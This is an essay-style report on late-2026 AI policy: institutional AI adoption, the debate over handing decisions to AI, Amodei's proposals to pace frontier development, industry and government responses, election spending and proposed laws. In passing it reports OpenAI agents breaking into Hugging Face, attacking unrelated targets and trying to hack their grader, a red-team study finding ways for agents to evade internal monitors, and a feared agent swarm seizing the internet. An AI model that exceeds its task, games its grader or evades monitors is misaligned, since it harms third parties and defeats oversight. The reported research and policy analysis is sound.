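Most people in the wider dispute have not commented on these particular cases. The table applies the arguments they have made elsewhere.

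| | Accelerationist | Safety advocate | Labour critic | Critical scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Veterans' agency** | Run the review again with newer models and complete contracts | Test the tool on known cases before anyone acts on its answers | Give staff time to reply, and bargain over job cuts | Ask veterans which services they rely on, and publish the reason for each cut |
| **Hospital** | Start using AI for screening now | Use it, track its errors, and keep doctors who can work without it | Let nurses overrule staffing scores | Check results separately for each group of patients, and let patients refuse |
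| **University** | Give everyone the best models | Teach people to check what models produce | Get lecturers' agreement before changing their work | Sign no contract until staff and students have debated it |
| **Army** | Adopt AI before rivals do | Limit the number of strikes to what people can properly check | Protect soldiers and engineers who refuse to take part | Stop using the system until outsiders have investigated, and compensate families |

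The four come closest to agreeing about breast screening, where researchers measured the benefit, radiologists kept control and a hospital can return to the old method. They disagree most about the army, because nobody can reverse a strike and secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about mistakes.

Accelerationists needn't defend everything an institution does quickly. Verdon's argument that central officials know too little counts heavily against having one engineer sort the contracts of 170 hospitals. Someone who took that argument seriously would give each hospital the tool and let its managers decide whether to use it.

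Safety advocates say the least about these cases, since most of their proposals concern models far more dangerous than AI that reads mammograms. But institutions that can't work without AI would find it very hard to obey an order to switch it off. A government that wants MIRI's off switch therefore has a reason to care whether its hospitals and tax offices keep people who can do the work without AI.

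### The argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making AI should take over. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

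Amodei denied holding the view. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

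Some employees' beliefs are not company policy, and Anthropic's rivals gain if the public thinks they are. There is also a serious argument for the employees' view. If an AI judge made half as many mistakes as a human judge, keeping the human would send more innocent people to prison. A critic can reply that defendants are owed a judge they can question and the public can remove.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, but less clear in a benefits office. Checking that a payslip adds up is a task, but deciding which claimants to investigate is a policy, even if an official calls it a software setting. An office could hand over a hundred tasks to a model one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and find that the model makes most of the choices that matter to claimants. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind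 of gradual transfer, in which nobody votes to put AI in charge.

Formal authority is therefore a poor measure of who is in control. Suppose one government lets a model set hospital budgets for a year but keeps the staff who used to set them. Another requires a minister to sign every budget the model prepares but has dismissed everyone else who could prepare one. The second government has given up more control, because its minister can reject the model's budget but has no one to prepare an alternative.

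## September to December 2026: calls for a slowdown and the midterm elections

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on all AI developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly. Safety advocates had wanted this since the pause letter of 2023, but Amodei's company was then ahead of its competitors.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's reasons

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Amodei signed the letter.

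On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the industry. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he says staff discussed the big risks a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months. His resignation is good evidence that people inside the companies were worried, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

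*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared four days later and gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

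Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the way current models misbehave, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's advice to reach capable systems quickly and then slow down. But researchers will probably be able to learn even more from next year's models, so a developer could always use the same argument to put off slowing down.

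### What the slowdown would involve

Amodei doesn't want training to stop. His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside experts the same sort of access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Governments would have to help, partly because some of these agreements could break the law.
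3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). That should let them notice if a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But they couldn't tell whether a company was going too fast until somebody defined an acceptable pace, and the September plan gave no figure. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how anyone would enforce it.

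Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can write a damning report but can't fine the company or stop a training run.

Access without penalties can still lead to improvements. In October the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes about three weeks of tests by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent inside OpenAI to avoid the company's monitors. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. That problem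 was fairly easy to fix, though, and Karpf's objection matters more when an evaluator recommends something that would make a company lose its lead.

### Replies from the industry and from Trump

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei almost immediately. Altman added that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety work has significant costs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

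The day after the essay appeared, Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also dismissed the alarm as a "hoax".

Some accelerationists saw an orchestrated campaign and blamed effective altruism, the movement that e/acc's name parodies. The July letter did take organised effort, and several of Anthropic's early investors had supported effective altruism. But campaigns for good causes are organised too. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of what the people discussing it believe, and Musk is hardly a follower of effective altruism.

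Their objection that a slowdown would protect incumbents is stronger. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, each can keep its place while spending less to defend it, as members of a cartel can. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law normally forbids rivals to make such deals.

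As with licensing, pacing would protect the leaders less if it exempted small companies, which could then catch up. Amodei also supports some policies that a company looking for protection would avoid. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits.

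The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain for safety work, so American companies would lose their lead unless China slowed down as well.

Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal them, so slower American progress would also slow China down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, that computing power can run more AI researchers, as well as more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. This is a good reason to think the United States could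 delay briefly without losing its lead. It is a weaker reason if the delay lasts for years, because China could build more chips, or if export controls fail.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

Other critics doubted that Amodei would accept much of a sacrifice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern could be genuine without making him a suitable person to set the pace. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

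Safety advocates had a similar complaint. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says the leader has more influence over how others behave. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are cheap and attract staff, but a long delay is expensive, and ambitious researchers may not like it.

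In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes taking the decision away from executives and giving it to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have no stake in the race, but it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions, and an American president who thinks winning at AI is everything would have little reason to obey it.

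### What the companies did

OpenAI had stopped some work before Amodei's essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires staff to write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use.

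OpenAI paused twice and stayed competitive, which weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided when to end them.

On 29 September the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, the accord carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promises, though the company would face bad publicity and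 perhaps the president's anger.

(The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This is confusing, because researchers use the word for systems far beyond today's.)

Amodei became more specific on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and create a power to hold back models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones.

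Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much these steps would slow AI down. He calculates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as progress sped up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He estimates that the six-week training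 delay would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make them 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they would still do work that would take a little over nine days with the new model, so they would lose less than five days. Repeated over six generations of models, the loss would come to about four weeks. Delaying a training run sets research back even less if researchers spend the time improving the method, because the run then produces a better model.

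Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop. His comparison is fair to the 14-day wait but leaves out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' abilities to alignment and safety, as a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

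Another proposal would be easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify it, and limit the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 64%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by a year. An auditor can measure how many chips a project uses, but also has to decide what the project is for. Training a model to follow instructions better might count as safety work or as an improvement in its abilities, and the company would have a reason to call it safety work.

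By early December no company had announced such a cap, and the industry had not agreed on a common limit on the pace of development. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI said in September that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the development Amodei wants to slow.

### Money in the midterm elections

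Americans voted for a new Congress on 3 November. Two political networks had raised money to influence its AI policy. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of stricter state laws. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Public First, led by two former congressmen from opposite parties, supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy group in February 2026. Both sides had money from the AI industry, but the accelerationist side started with much more.

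Cryptocurrency money is easy to confuse with AI money because Fairshake, the main crypto network, and Leading the Future share a strategist and both get money from Andreessen's firm. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, who lost. If such a group attacks a candidate who wants to regulate both industries, its spending is evidence of what crypto investors want, and counting it as AI spending would exaggerate the AI total.

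The best-known midterm contest over AI was decided in June, when Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Accelerationists can read his defeat as a warning to other legislators that writing AI laws will bring them a rich opponent. That warning might influence Congress even if no voter cared about AI.

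A group in Leading the Future's network ran advertisements attacking Bores over his former job at Palantir and that company's work for the immigration authorities, rather than for writing the RAISE Act. Supporters of regulation can cite this as evidence that the group's strategists did not think voters disliked the act.

Bores's defeat doesn't show which side understands voters better, because the result combines the effects of AI and every other issue. A candidate who loses by four percentage points might have gained three from her position on AI and lost seven from her position on rent, or AI might have made no difference. Bores also faced several other candidates, and voters may have preferred one of them. Counting how many of a network's candidates won is no better, because a network that mostly supports safe incumbents will win most of its races whatever it spends.

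### Data centres and opinion polls

Voters had a more direct say on data centres through local ballot measures to restrict their construction, of which CNBC counted 41 in 10 states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that opponents of data centres won almost all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

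These results show what voters think of data centres, not what they think of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a noisy data centre next door. The measures also reached the ballot in places where people already objected, so the results don't represent the whole country. Still, local votes could slow AI without anyone intending it. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to pay more for sites or build abroad, and the critical scholars' campaign over pollution will have helped bring about the slowdown that safety advocates want.

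In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). Majorities in both parties chose "too fast".

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. The question is about a possibility, so someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". The combined figure also doesn't show how many people were very concerned.

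The polls are evidence against the claim that most Americans want AI development to speed up, but legislators can learn little from them about which policies people want. A person who answers "too fast" might want a treaty, protection for her job or fewer chatbots at her children's school. She may also care more about the price of food when she votes, in which case a candidate gains little by agreeing with her about AI.

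### What power the new proposals would give

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the three proposals with the White House accord and that autumn's international agreements.

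| | Status | Main power or promise | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, Representative Lori Trahan | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator |
| **MONITOR Act**, Senator Adam Schiff | Proposed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast abilities grow | The regulator |
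| **White House accord** | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | The company |
| **Paris Call** | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody new |
| **US–China statements** | Announced | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody new |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing, so Andreessen's warning about capture applies most strongly to it. Under the other two bills, the regulator would have to act before a release did harm. The FRONTIER Act would require less of developers, but they might be as unsure of the rules as Anthropic was in June if the regulator can block models without binding standards. Lifland, like Amodei, wants the government to be able to block models, but doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because the science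 of measuring risk is too immature.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government directly limit the speed of progress. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position. But most of its measures would only take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher and well after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

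The international agreements give institutions much less. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call on 9 November, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate.

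In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

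These arrangements don't let either government inspect the other's data centres, so they couldn't support the global slowdown that Amodei or MIRI wants. The reporting channel could still help if, for example, runaway agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals. US officials could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them.
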